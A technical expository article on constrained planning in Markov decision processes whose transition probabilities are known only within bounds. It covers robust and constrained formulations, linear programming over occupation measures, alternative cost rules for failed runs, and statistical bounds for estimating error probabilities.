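# Planning in Markov decision processes with limits on both cost and error probability when the transition probabilities are uncertain

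## What is the planning problem, and what does it mean that the probabilities are only partly known?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The model dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it to manage inventories. It is now also used for machine maintenance, medical treatment and robot control. Planning in an MDP means finding a rule for choosing actions that does well on average.

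A planner often has to consider both speed and safety. For example, a delivery robot should reach its destination quickly and very rarely fall down the stairs. Speed is measured by expected cost, and safety by the probability of ever reaching a state from which the robot cannot recover. Both depend on the probability that each action leads to each possible next state, which the planner usually has to estimate from limited data. The planning problem is to keep the expected cost low and the probability of failure under a limit, even though the true probabilities may differ from the estimates.

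### Cost and error in a known model

An MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state $s_0$, a cost $c(s,a) \ge 0$ for using action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which give the chance that the next state is $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The planner sees $s_0$, picks an action $a_0$ and incurs the cost $c(s_0,a_0)$. The next state $s_1$ is drawn from the distribution $P(\cdot \mid s_0,a_0)$, the planner picks $a_1$, and so on. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

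A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing actions. In general, the choice may depend on the whole history so far and may be random. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. A randomised policy may choose actions at random, while a deterministic policy never does. The simpler kinds have practical advantages, as Grand-Clément (2026) notes in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, because a history-dependent policy can be hard to store and a randomised one can be hard to explain to practitioners when the actions are treatments for patients.

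A policy and a set of transition probabilities together determine how likely every possible run is, and from that follow the two quantities the planner wants to control. The expected total cost is

$$C(\pi,P) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

the average, over runs, of everything the planner pays. For this sum to stay finite, runs must sooner or later stop costing anything, so one usually assumes that every run ends in some state where costs are zero. Much of the literature avoids the difficulty by discounting, which means multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. That is equivalent to a chance of $1-\gamma$ at each step that the whole process stops. Discounting makes the mathematics smoother, but it fits some costs badly: a battery that loses charge late in the run has still lost it. A theorem proved for discounted costs therefore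 needs a second look before anyone applies it to total cost.

Some states are error states. The system must avoid them, and once it enters one it never leaves. The error probability is

$$R(\pi,P) = \Pr\nolimits^{\pi,P}\big[\,s_t \text{ is an error state for some } t\,\big].$$

The error probability covers the whole run, so a robot with a 0.001 chance of an accident at each of 100 steps has an error probability of about 0.095. This probability can be expressed as a cost by assigning a fictitious cost of 1 to entering an error state and 0 to everything else. Because a run can enter an error state at most once, the expected total of this cost equals the error probability. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) uses a reformulation of this kind, which turns a limit on risk into a limit on an expected sum. The sum has to be undiscounted,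 since a discount would make late accidents count for less than early ones.

The problem then comes in two usual forms. In one, the planner minimises expected cost subject to a limit $\delta$ on the error probability:

$$\min_{\pi}\; C(\pi,P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R(\pi,P) \le \delta .$$

In the other form, there is also a limit $\kappa$ on the expected cost, and the planner looks for any policy with $C(\pi,P) \le \kappa$ and $R(\pi,P) \le \delta$, or for a proof that none exists. Solving the minimisation problem also answers this yes-or-no question, since the minimum can be compared with $\kappa$. Conversely, answering the question for different values of $\kappa$ narrows down the minimum. Because $\kappa$ limits an average, single runs may cost much more.

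The limit $\delta$ sets the acceptable error probability directly, and this is normally the figure that a regulator or a safety engineer knows. If the limit were replaced by a large penalty for errors, added to the cost, the penalty would fix how much extra cost is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk, and the error probability would only follow from that trade-off.

### From one model to a set of models

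So far $P$ was given, but in applications somebody has to estimate it. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003) note in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that optimal policies are often very sensitive to the transition probabilities. The planner therefore faces two kinds of uncertainty, chance and ignorance. If a corridor leads to an accident with probability 0.10, a planner who knows that number exactly still faces chance. A planner who knows only that the number lies between 0.05 and 0.15 also faces ignorance, which more data would reduce.

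An ambiguity set, written $\mathcal{P}$ and called an uncertainty set by many authors, contains every collection of transition probabilities that the planner considers possible, without assigning weights to them. The single best estimate is called the nominal model. A Bayesian planner would also put a probability distribution over the models, but Nilim and El Ghaoui object that this requires complete knowledge of a prior distribution, which planners seldom have.

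The most common ambiguity set gives each transition probability a lower and an upper bound, and an MDP with such bounds is called an interval MDP. The probabilities for each state and action must still sum to one, so they cannot vary independently within their bounds. If an accident becomes more likely, for example, some other outcome must become less likely.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork and must take either a short corridor or a long one. Each leads to the goal or to an accident, which is the error state, and the run ends there. The robot incurs the cost when it chooses the corridor, whatever happens afterwards. The limit on the error probability is $\delta = 0.05$.

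| | Short corridor | Long corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 10 |
| Nominal error probability | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Range of the error probability | [0.05, 0.15] | [0.005, 0.02] |
| Resulting range for reaching the goal | [0.85, 0.95] | [0.98, 0.995] |

The robot incurs the cost when it chooses an action, so its expected cost is the same in every model in the set. The uncertainty about the model affects only the error probability.

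Both ranges for the error probability exclude zero because much of the theory assumes that all models in the ambiguity set have the same support, which is the set of transitions with probability above zero. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, build this assumption into their definition of an interval MDP: a lower bound may be zero only if the upper bound is zero too. Suppose a robot patrols the same circuit forever, with an accident probability of $\varepsilon$ per lap. The error probability is 0 if $\varepsilon$ is zero, but 1 if $\varepsilon$ is even one in a billion. An interval that includes both zero and positive values therefore contains models with completely different long-run behaviour. With a common support, the planner can work out once, from the graph of possible transitions, which states can lead to an error.

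### Rectangular sets

A second structural assumption is that the ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that the choice of probabilities for one state and action does not restrict the choice for any other. The word comes from the shape of the set. In the corridor example, the possible pairs of error probabilities fill a rectangle when the short corridor's is plotted on one axis and the long corridor's on the other.

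Suilen and colleagues illustrate the alternatives with a model that has three unknown probabilities: $x$ and $y$ for two actions in the same state, and $z$ for an action in a different state. If each may take any value in [0.1, 0.9], the set is rectangular. If $y$ must equal $2x$, the two actions in the first state depend on each other, but the states remain independent. This weaker property is called s-rectangularity. If $z$ must also equal $x$, the dependence extends across states and neither property holds.

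In practice, uncertain probabilities often depend on each other. If a wet floor causes the accidents in both corridors, for example, the two error probabilities rise and fall together, and the possible pairs form a narrow diagonal band inside the rectangle. A planner who uses the whole rectangle also guards against pairs that cannot occur, such as 0.15 for the short corridor and 0.005 for the long one.

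Planners accept this pessimism because the alternative is so hard to compute. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) states that without rectangularity, the guaranteed result becomes less conservative but the associated problems become harder. Grand-Clément presents the result that, for general convex ambiguity sets, finding the worst case of even one fixed deterministic policy is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect that none exists. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), rectangular and s-rectangular sets are in general the only ones for which dynamic programming, the standard method of working through a problem state by state, gives the right answer.

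### Nature as an opponent

A policy is robust if its guarantee holds for every model in the ambiguity set. Researchers usually picture this as a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an imagined opponent, called nature, then picks the most harmful transition probabilities in the set. If the guarantee holds for nature's worst choice, it also holds for every other choice, including the true probabilities if they are in the set.

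Nature can be static, choosing the probabilities once for the whole run, or dynamic, free to choose them again at each step. Under dynamic nature, the same action in the same state can have different transition probabilities on a second visit. The distinction matters only when a run can return to a state, so it makes no difference in the corridor example, which has a single decision.

Static nature fits the usual situation, in which the true probabilities are constant but unknown. It also lets a policy learn from the outcomes it observes. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the planner keeps returning to a fork. One action leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but there are two possible models and the planner does not know which action is which. A stationary policy can do no better than toss a coin at every visit, so it reaches the good state half the time. A policy with memory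 tosses the coin once, observes the result and chooses correctly from then on. Memory would not help against dynamic nature, because nature could swap the two actions between visits.

Yet most algorithms assume dynamic nature. Dynamic nature can do everything static nature can and more, so its worst case is at least as bad, and a guarantee against it also covers the static case. Nilim and El Ghaoui build the ambiguity set on the assumption that the probabilities are constant, but they find the static game hard to solve, so they solve the dynamic one to get an upper bound on cost. The two worst cases are equal for a single expected reward, a rectangular set and stationary policies, a result that Suilen and colleagues credit to Garud Iyengar. That result covers only one quantity, while the planner here has to limit both cost and error probability.

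The reward the planner can guarantee may also depend on whether nature chooses the transition probabilities before or after seeing the action. In another example by Suilen and colleagues, with an s-rectangular set, the planner can guarantee an expected reward of 75 if nature chooses first, but only 55 if nature sees the action first. In a fully rectangular set the order does not matter, because nature can choose the probabilities for each action separately.

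### The robust problem

Replacing each quantity by its worst value over the ambiguity set gives the robust version of the first form:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} C(\pi,P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P) \le \delta .$$

Here "sup" stands for the largest value, or for the least upper bound where no largest value exists. In the second form the planner looks for a policy with

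$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} C(\pi,P) \le \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}} R(\pi,P) \le \delta .$$

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (Varagapriya, 2025) states the problem the same way for discounted costs and any number of limits.

The worst-case cost and the worst-case error probability may come from different models. Suppose the robot faces a door that sometimes jams, with a staircase behind it. In a model where the door jams often, the robot seldom gets near the stairs but wastes time, so the cost is highest. In a model where the door opens easily, the robot is faster but more likely to fall, so the error probability is highest.

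Taking the worst cases of cost and error probability separately does not make the limits too strict. The worst cost is at most $\kappa$ and the worst error probability is at most $\delta$ exactly when every model in the set respects both limits. The two worst values together can still be too pessimistic as a prediction, because there may be no single model that attains both. An algorithm that combines cost and risk into one weighted sum, and then takes the worst case of that sum over the models, solves a different problem.

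### Where the problem comes from

Researchers first studied the parts of this problem separately. Robust MDPs go back at least to a 1973 paper by Jay Satia and Roy Lave on uncertain transition probabilities, and Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean introduced a version with intervals in 1997. The modern theory began a few years later, when Nilim and El Ghaoui and, independently, Iyengar showed how to compute the worst case efficiently for rectangular sets. All of this work considered a single objective.

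The theory of constrained MDPs deals with limits on further quantities. Its standard reference, Eitan Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), treats limits on expected total cost when the probabilities are known, largely by linear programming. The idea of risk as an error probability came in through machine learning. Geibel (2001), in *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk*, defined risk as the probability of entering a "fatal state" and posed the constrained problem with a threshold chosen by the user, although many accounts begin with the later paper by Geibel and Wysotzki (2005). Until then, risk in the field had mostly meant the variance of the return.

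*Robust optimal policies for Markov decision processes with safety-threshold constraints* (Dimitrova, Fu and Topcu, 2016) combined these lines of work. It bounds the worst-case probability of reaching an error state and, subject to that bound, maximises the worst-case expected reward. This is the first form above, with reward in place of cost. Its algorithm tracks a budget as part of the state and is conservative, so it can reject policies that respect the limit. Progress since then has been slow. Varagapriya reviewed the field nine years later and found that research on constrained MDPs with uncertain data had dealt mostly with uncertain costs. The review attributed the scarcity of work on uncertain transition probabilities to the problem's computational difficulty.

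## How is the problem solved when the probabilities are known?

A planner who knows the transition probabilities can solve the problem exactly by linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints. Expected cost and error probability are complicated functions of the policy, because each choice affects which states come later, but they are linear functions of how often the policy uses each action in each state. The planner therefore solves for these frequencies and then converts them into a policy.

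### A linear program over visits

Suppose every run ends in a goal state or an error state, where costs stop. For every other state $s$ and action $a$, let $x(s,a)$ be the expected number of times a run uses action $a$ in state $s$. These numbers form the policy's occupation measure. They may exceed 1 because they are expected counts, not probabilities.

In the earlier example of the robot at the jamming door, suppose each push costs 1. A push gets the robot through to the goal with probability 0.24, sends it down the stairs with probability 0.01, and leaves the door shut with probability 0.75, in which case the robot pushes again. Let $x$ be the expected number of pushes. The robot pushes once at the start and once more after each push that leaves the door shut, which happens $0.75x$ times in expectation, so $x = 1 + 0.75x$ and $x = 4$. The expected cost is $4 \times 1 = 4$, and the error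 probability is $4 \times 0.01 = 0.04$.

The same balance holds in larger models. For each state, the expected number of departures equals the expected number of arrivals, counting the start of the run as an arrival in $s_0$. The planner therefore solves

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{x \ge 0}\;\; & \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \\
\text{subject to}\;\; & \sum_{a} x(s,a) = \mathbf{1}[s=s_0] + \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every } s, \\
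& \sum_{s,a} P(\text{error} \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \le \delta .
\end{aligned}
$$

The sums run over the states where the run has not yet ended, and $\mathbf{1}[s=s_0]$ equals 1 for the starting state and 0 for all others. The first line is the expected cost. The second contains the balance equations, or flow constraints. The third limits the error probability, which is the expected total of the fictitious cost of 1 for entering an error state. Here $P(\text{error} \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads directly from $s$ to an error state. A planner who also has a limit $\kappa$ on expected cost adds it as another linear constraint and checks whether a solution exists.

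The solution gives the policy directly:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{b} x(s,b)} .$$

In states that the robot never visits, any action will do. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) proves that this kind of program is correct for any number of reachability goals, each of which is a required probability of reaching a given set of states. If every run ends in either the goal or an error, limiting the error probability to 0.05 is the same as requiring the robot to reach the goal with probability at least 0.95.

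Without discounting, the expected counts can be infinite, since a robot may circle forever. Etessami and colleagues avoid this by first deleting every state from which no target is reachable. The resulting program has one variable for each state and action and about one constraint for each state, so it is solvable in polynomial time. But it relies on a single set of transition probabilities, because these appear in the flow constraints. With an ambiguity set, the same policy has a different occupation measure in each model, so the method no longer applies directly.

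### The corridor example and the trade-off curve

In the corridor example, the robot makes one decision, so there are only two variables: the probability $x_S$ of taking the short corridor and the probability $x_L$ of taking the long one. With the nominal probabilities, the program is

$$\min\; 2x_S + 10x_L \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_S + x_L = 1, \quad 0.10\,x_S + 0.01\,x_L \le 0.05 .$$

The short corridor has the lower cost, so the robot should use it as often as the limit allows. Replacing $x_L$ by $1-x_S$ turns the limit into $0.01 + 0.09\,x_S \le 0.05$, so the largest allowed value is $x_S = 0.444$. The robot chooses at random at the fork and takes the short corridor in about 44 runs out of 100. The expected cost is $10 - 8 \times 0.444 = 6.44$.

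Each policy corresponds to a point on a graph, with its error probability on one axis and its expected cost on the other. The short corridor is the point (0.10, 2), the long one is (0.01, 10), and the mixtures lie on the straight line between them. With more states, the possible points fill a convex polygon whose corners belong to deterministic policies. *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker) uses this shape to compute the trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, which consists of the points where neither quantity can improve without making the other worse. The best policy under a limit $\delta$ is at the point where the curve meets that limit, usually between two corners.

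This is also why a fixed penalty for errors cannot replace the limit. Suppose the planner replaces the limit with a penalty $D$ for each error. The short corridor then costs $2 + 0.10D$ on average and the long one $10 + 0.01D$. The two are equal when $D = 8/0.09$, or about 88.9. The robot always takes the short corridor if $D$ is lower, with an error probability of 10%, and always takes the long one if $D$ is higher, with an error probability of 1%. At exactly that value, both corridors and all mixtures of them cost the same, including mixtures that break the limit, so no penalty makes the mixture with a 5% error probability the unique optimum.

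The value 88.9 is still useful as the rate at which cost falls when the error limit $\delta$ is relaxed. As long as $\delta$ stays between 0.01 and 0.10, allowing one more percentage point of error probability saves about 0.89 units of cost. Penalties are also useful in computation. Forejt and colleagues solve a series of ordinary MDPs with different weights on the objectives. Each solution gives a point on the boundary, and they build the curve from these points. In their benchmarks, this was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times as large. Etessami and colleagues prove that the number of corners can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the model, but they also show how to approximate the curve to any chosen accuracy in polynomial time.

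### Why the policy needs lots but no memory

The program also shows why the planner can ignore history. If a policy meets the limit and its expected counts are finite, those counts satisfy the flow constraints, however much memory the policy uses. Dividing them as in the formula above gives a stationary policy with the same counts, and therefore the same expected cost and error probability.

If every run ends within a bounded time and at least one policy satisfies the limit, some stationary policy is optimal. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) cites the general theorem in Altman's book for this result. Varagapriya cites the corresponding result for discounted costs, again with a linear program.

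With a limit, the optimal policy may have to randomise. An MDP without limits always has an optimal deterministic policy, but in the corridor example a deterministic robot would have to take the long corridor every time, at a cost of 10 instead of 6.44. A linear program has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of non-zero variables is at most the number of constraints. Here there is one constraint per state plus one for the limit. Every visited state needs at least one non-zero variable, for the action taken there, so at most one state can have a second. With one limit, the robot therefore has to choose at random in at most one state, and only between two actions.

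Even so, some applications call for deterministic policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should not change lanes at random. However, finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard. Suppose the robot arrives at random at one of a hundred forks, each with its own short and long corridor. A deterministic policy must choose the forks where the robot takes the short corridor, saving as much cost as possible while keeping the total risk below $\delta$. This is the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit. Randomisation makes it easy because the planner can then pack a fraction of an item.

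However, McMahan gives a polynomial-time approximation algorithm for problems with a fixed number of steps. It finds a deterministic policy that respects the limit and comes as close to the best such policy as the user wishes. The algorithm minimises the limited quantity while requiring a certain value of the objective, and records in the state how much of that value the remaining steps must provide. Rounding these amounts keeps the number of states manageable. The method works for one limit on an expected total, and so also for a limit on the error probability, but it does not allow a second such limit. Finding any deterministic policy that satisfies limits on both expected cost and error probability is NP-hard.

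### When stationary policies are not enough

The argument that policies don't need memory depends on undiscounted totals and finite counts. Without these assumptions, the optimum may not exist, or every stationary policy may fall well short of it.

Savas, Verginis and colleagues (2021), in *On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints*, study discounted cost with the requirement to reach a goal with the highest possible probability. In their example, an agent can either wait for free or pay 1 to move to the goal. If it moves with probability $p$ at each step, it reaches the goal with certainty for every $p$ above zero, and its expected discounted cost is

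$$\frac{p}{1-\gamma(1-p)} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, the cost is about 0.092 for $p = 0.01$ and 0.0099 for $p = 0.001$. Waiting longer always lowers the cost, but an agent that waits forever never arrives, so no policy is optimal, even with memory. Savas and colleagues prove that a stationary policy can still come as close as desired to the lowest possible cost. They build it by finding the lowest-cost policy among the actions that can still give the highest chance of success, and then giving every other such action a tiny probability. With undiscounted cost, waiting no longer helps, because the cost of 1 counts in full whenever the agent incurs it.

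A more serious failure arises when the planner maximises the probability of reaching the goal, with a limit on the error probability and no cost for waiting. *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a three-state example in which a robot can wait or make an attempt. With one choice of numbers, an attempt reaches the goal with probability 0.09, ends in an error with probability 0.01 and otherwise changes nothing. The limit on the error probability is 0.09.

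A stationary policy that makes attempts with any positive probability continues until one succeeds or fails, so its error probability is 0.10, which is above the limit. The only permitted stationary policy is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal. A robot with memory can choose at random once, at the start, to keep attempting until the run ends (with probability 0.9) or to wait forever. Its error probability is then exactly 0.09, and it reaches the goal with probability 0.81. With other numbers, the difference between the two kinds of policy in the probability of reaching the goal can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

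This happens because a stationary policy cannot decide once and for all to give up. If the model had a stop action that ended the run safely, a stationary policy could choose at random between attempting and stopping, and do just as well. A positive cost for each step of waiting would also remove the difficulty in cost minimisation, because a policy that might wait forever would have infinite expected cost.

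Omidi and colleagues solve the general case by giving a reward of 1 for every step spent in the goal. Since the robot never leaves the goal, its long-run average reward equals the probability of getting there. Their linear program has two sets of variables, one for the long-run share of time spent in each state and action, and one for the flow before the robot settles into its long-run behavior. Each set yields a stationary policy. The robot starts with the policy for the early phase and switches permanently to the other at a random time, so it only has to remember whether it has switched. Ávila and Junca published an equivalent program in 2021, but derived a stationary policy from it. The example with three states proves that such a policy can be far from optimal.

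The practical gain was smaller in a test with a simulated ship that crosses a windy river, avoids an island and may anchor in shallow water. Across 12 safety levels, the switching policy increased the probability of reaching port by up to 15.96%, from 0.138 to 0.160, and at three levels it made no difference. The test compared it with the stationary policy from the same linear program, which is not necessarily the best stationary policy.

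### What should a failed run cost?

A stochastic shortest path problem is the task of reaching a goal at the lowest expected cost. An error state is a dead end, meaning a state from which the goal can't be reached. The classical theory assumes that some policy reaches the goal with certainty. If none does, and costs continue in the dead end, every policy has infinite expected cost. The planner then has to decide how to count the cost of runs that fail.

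The linear program above counts all cost incurred up to a failure and none afterwards. This is natural if the cost is money or fuel, which is spent whether or not the run succeeds. But it can favor policies that fail early, because failing early keeps the total cost low. *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (Roche, Watanabe and Chanel) gives an example with two routes. The safe route always reaches the goal at a cost of 20. The risky route reaches it with probability 0.4 at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. The risky route fails more often and costs more when it succeeds, yet its expected total cost is $0.4 \times 25 + 0.6 \times 5 = 13$, well below 20.

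A limit on the error probability reduces this distortion but does not remove it. With $\delta = 0.05$, the planner takes the risky route with probability 0.083, which raises the error probability to the limit. The expected total cost falls to 19.42, although the average cost of the successful runs rises to 20.18.

The table shows what different rules recommend for the two corridors and for these two routes.

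| What the planner minimises | Corridors | Safe and risky route |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, with error probability at most 0.05 | Short with probability 0.444; error probability 0.05 | Risky with probability 0.083; error probability 0.05 |
| Cost of successful runs, with error probability at most 0.05 | Short with probability 0.444; error probability 0.05 | Always safe; error probability 0 |
| Error probability first, then cost | Always long; error probability 0.01 | Always safe; error probability 0 |
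| Total cost plus a penalty of 10 per error, with no limit | Always short; error probability 0.10 | Always risky; error probability 0.60 |

#### Counting only successful runs

Roche and colleagues propose minimising the expected cost conditional on success. In their example, a firefighting drone crashes after ten seconds. Its flight did nothing to put out the fire, so the operator cares only about how many drones arrive and how quickly.

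In the corridor example, this changes the figure but not the policy. Out of 100 runs, about 40 succeed through the short corridor and 55 through the long one, so the average cost of a successful run is $(0.40 \times 2 + 0.55 \times 10)/0.95 = 6.63$. This is higher than 6.44 because most of the failures happen in the short corridor.

The conditional cost is generally harder to minimise. It is the expected cost from successful runs divided by the probability of success, and this ratio is not linear in the occupation measure. The best policy may also no longer be stationary. Suppose an agent can try a slow method, which costs 5 and succeeds with probability 0.1 but lets the agent try again if it fails. It can also try a fast method, which costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.6 but otherwise leads to a dead end. The required probability of success is 0.64. Trying the slow method once and then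 the fast one meets this requirement exactly, with a conditional cost of 5.84. A stationary policy that chooses randomly between the methods at each step can achieve a conditional cost of 6.13 at best.

Roche and colleagues prove that the agent needs to remember only its accumulated cost. If costs are whole numbers and no run may exceed a fixed budget, the planner can add this cost to the state. An optimal policy then needs at most one random draw, at the start, between two deterministic policies. Their algorithm guesses the best ratio, solves a problem without a ratio and updates the guess. In this simpler problem, a failed run contributes zero and a run that succeeds at total cost $C$ contributes $C - \Lambda$, where $\Lambda$ depends on the guess and the required probability of success.

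Conditional cost removes the incentive to fail at low cost, but this formula shows that it creates an unwanted incentive to abandon high-cost runs. Once a run has cost more than $\Lambda$, a success makes the result worse than a failure would. For example, crashing a drone that is running late gives a better result than letting it arrive, as long as enough other drones arrive.

On 16 benchmark models, the method reduced conditional cost by 10 to 50% on average compared with a safety-first planner. The linear program with a penalty reduced it by 0 to 40%. Much of the improvement comes from accepting more failures, which the safety-first planner never does. Roche and colleagues also acknowledge that, of the methods compared, only the new one was designed to minimise conditional cost.

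Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, had already posed the problem of minimising conditional cost under a limit on the failure probability, although Roche and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no existing planner targets this objective. Otsubo's approximate method replaces the failure probability with a discounted quantity that is never smaller, so a policy that satisfies the approximate limit also satisfies the true one. Roche and colleagues add an exact algorithm for whole-number costs and a fixed budget.

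#### Safety first

Another rule, called lexicographic, first maximizes the probability of success and then uses cost to choose among the safest policies. One version, S3P, compares the cost of successful runs, while another, MCMP, compares the total cost up to a dead end. Neither version needs a limit $\delta$ or accepts a lower probability of success to reduce cost.

The drawback of the lexicographic rule is that cost has no influence on the level of safety it chooses. In *GUBS*, Freire and Delgado (2017) illustrate this with a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. The person can use a perfectly safe bridge 10,000 metres upstream or swim. Each stroke moves the swimmer forward with probability 0.8 and otherwise one square towards the waterfall. If the swimmer enters 50 squares above the waterfall and needs five successful strokes, the chance of going over is less than one in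 a billion billion. Under the rule, the person still uses the bridge. Freire and Delgado prove that the rule can accept an arbitrarily large extra cost for an arbitrarily small gain in safety.

#### Penalties and utilities

Adding a penalty for failure lets the planner trade safety against cost, but the right size of the penalty depends on the model. Freire and Delgado prove that, for any given model, a large enough penalty makes the planner prefer a policy with a higher probability of success. But for any penalty fixed in advance, there is another model in which the planner prefers the less safe policy. The same is true of a discount factor.

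Adding a penalty to a problem that already has a limit can also make the limit redundant. In one benchmark, Roche and colleagues found that a penalty of 100 made success certain whatever success probability they required. With a penalty of 50, the success probability was about 0.94 even when they required only 0.15. A penalty belongs in the objective if failure has a real financial cost, such as replacing a robot, but it is a poor way to reach a chosen error probability.

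As an alternative, Freire and Delgado propose a utility function that adds a fixed bonus $K$ for success to a bounded term that falls as the cost rises. If the cost term lies between 0 and 1 and $K$ is greater than 1, every success is better than every failure, in any model. The optimal policy may still accept a higher error probability to reduce the cost. With $K = 1$, for example, a policy can have a higher expected utility than one that always succeeds, but only if it succeeds at least half the time. This guarantee is weak for a user who needs an error probability below 5%, and no formula gives the value of $K$ for a chosen limit. The optimal policy also depends on the cost so far, so this method too needs a larger state.

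#### Learning to reach a goal at low cost

The same questions come up in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its policy by trial and error and has no transition probabilities to put into a linear program. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) minimize expected cost subject to a required probability $p$ of reaching a goal safely. They count discounted cost in all runs, including those that fail. With undiscounted totals and a single starting state, this problem can be written as a constrained MDP, as in the linear program at the start of this section. They state that their version cannot, and the obstacle is that they use discounting and require the limit to hold from every state where it is achievable.

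RAPCPO, a method by Pan and colleagues, learns a function that gives a lower bound on the probability of safe success. The bound is valid but can be very loose, because discounting shrinks it with every step to the goal. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that is certain to reach the goal after 200 steps gets a bound of only 0.13. RAPCPO therefore divides the bound by the average discount over successful runs, which gives a more realistic estimate but not a guaranteed lower bound. In states where the estimate is at least $p$, the algorithm lowers the cost while trying to keep success likely. Elsewhere it only tries to raise the probability of success.

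The convergence theorem is similarly limited. It shows that learning settles at a stationary point of a substitute objective, where small changes to the policy bring no further improvement, but it does not guarantee that the final policy meets the required probability.

In simulations, the method achieved lower costs than competing methods, usually with similar or higher success rates. With $p = 0.5$ and random disturbances to the robots' actions, it succeeded in 94% of runs with a hopping robot and 80% with a running one. On two tasks without such disturbances, it reached the goal in 78% and 89% of runs, compared with 62% and 74% for an earlier method given the same amount of training.

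These success rates are far above the required 50%, so $p$ works more as a tuning parameter than as a limit that the lowest-cost policy just meets. Pan and colleagues varied $p$ for the hopping robot. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost, while values from 0.8 upwards raised the cost sharply for little extra success. With $p = 0$, which requires no success, the robot hardly moved because standing still had the lowest cost.

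## Where do the bounds on the probabilities come from, and what do they certify?

The ambiguity set usually comes from data. Someone takes an action $a$ in a state $s$ many times, on the real system or in a simulator, and records the next state each time. If $k$ of the $n$ trials lead to $s'$, the observed frequency $\hat p = k/n$ is the natural estimate of $P(s' \mid s,a)$, and these frequencies together form the nominal model. A statistical bound on the distance between each frequency and the true probability $p$ then determines the ambiguity set.

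### Hoeffding intervals

Most methods use an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For $n$ independent trials,

$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat p - p| \ge h\,\big] \le 2e^{-2nh^2}.$$

The probability refers to the data: $p$ is fixed, and $\hat p$ varies from one set of trials to the next. Setting the right-hand side equal to a chosen failure rate $\beta$ and solving for $h$ gives

$$h = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\beta)}{2n}} .$$

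The interval from $\hat p - h$ to $\hat p + h$, cut off at 0 and 1, then contains $p$ with probability at least $1-\beta$.

In the corridor example, the error probability of the short corridor lies between 0.05 and 0.15, a half-width of 0.05 around the estimate of 0.10. With $\beta = 0.05$, this interval takes $\ln(40)/(2 \times 0.05^2)$, or 738 trials, of which about 74 end in an accident. Halving the width would take four times as many trials. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.001 only about doubles the number, to 1,521, because $\beta$ appears only inside the logarithm.

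### Exact bounds for rare errors

For the long corridor, the goal is to show that the error probability is at most 0.02 when the observed frequency is 0.01. This needs only an upper bound, so $\ln(1/\beta)$ replaces $\ln(2/\beta)$, but a half-width of 0.01 still takes 14,979 trials.

The number is so high because Hoeffding's bound takes no account of the size of $p$. The variance of a single trial is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a fair coin but only about 0.01 for an event with probability 0.01, so the frequencies of rare events vary much less than the bound allows for. The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the binomial distribution itself. Its one-sided upper bound $\bar p$ after $k$ errors in $n$ trials is the solution of

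$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, \bar p^{\,i} (1-\bar p)^{n-i} = \beta .$$

If the true probability were higher than $\bar p$, so few errors would occur with a probability below $\beta$.

Suppose the robot has 6 accidents in 600 trials. If the true error probability were 0.02, the chance of 6 or fewer accidents would be 0.044. This is below 0.05, so the data certify with 95% confidence that the error probability is below 0.02. With 5 accidents in 500 trials, the chance is 0.065, which is too high. At this accident rate, the exact bound needs about 600 trials and Hoeffding's needs 15,000. If no accidents occur, 149 trials are enough.

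The planner has to fix the number of trials in advance and may still fail to certify the bound it needs. Even if the true error probability is 0.01, 600 trials produce more than 6 accidents about 39% of the time, and the planner then cannot certify that the error probability is at most 0.02.

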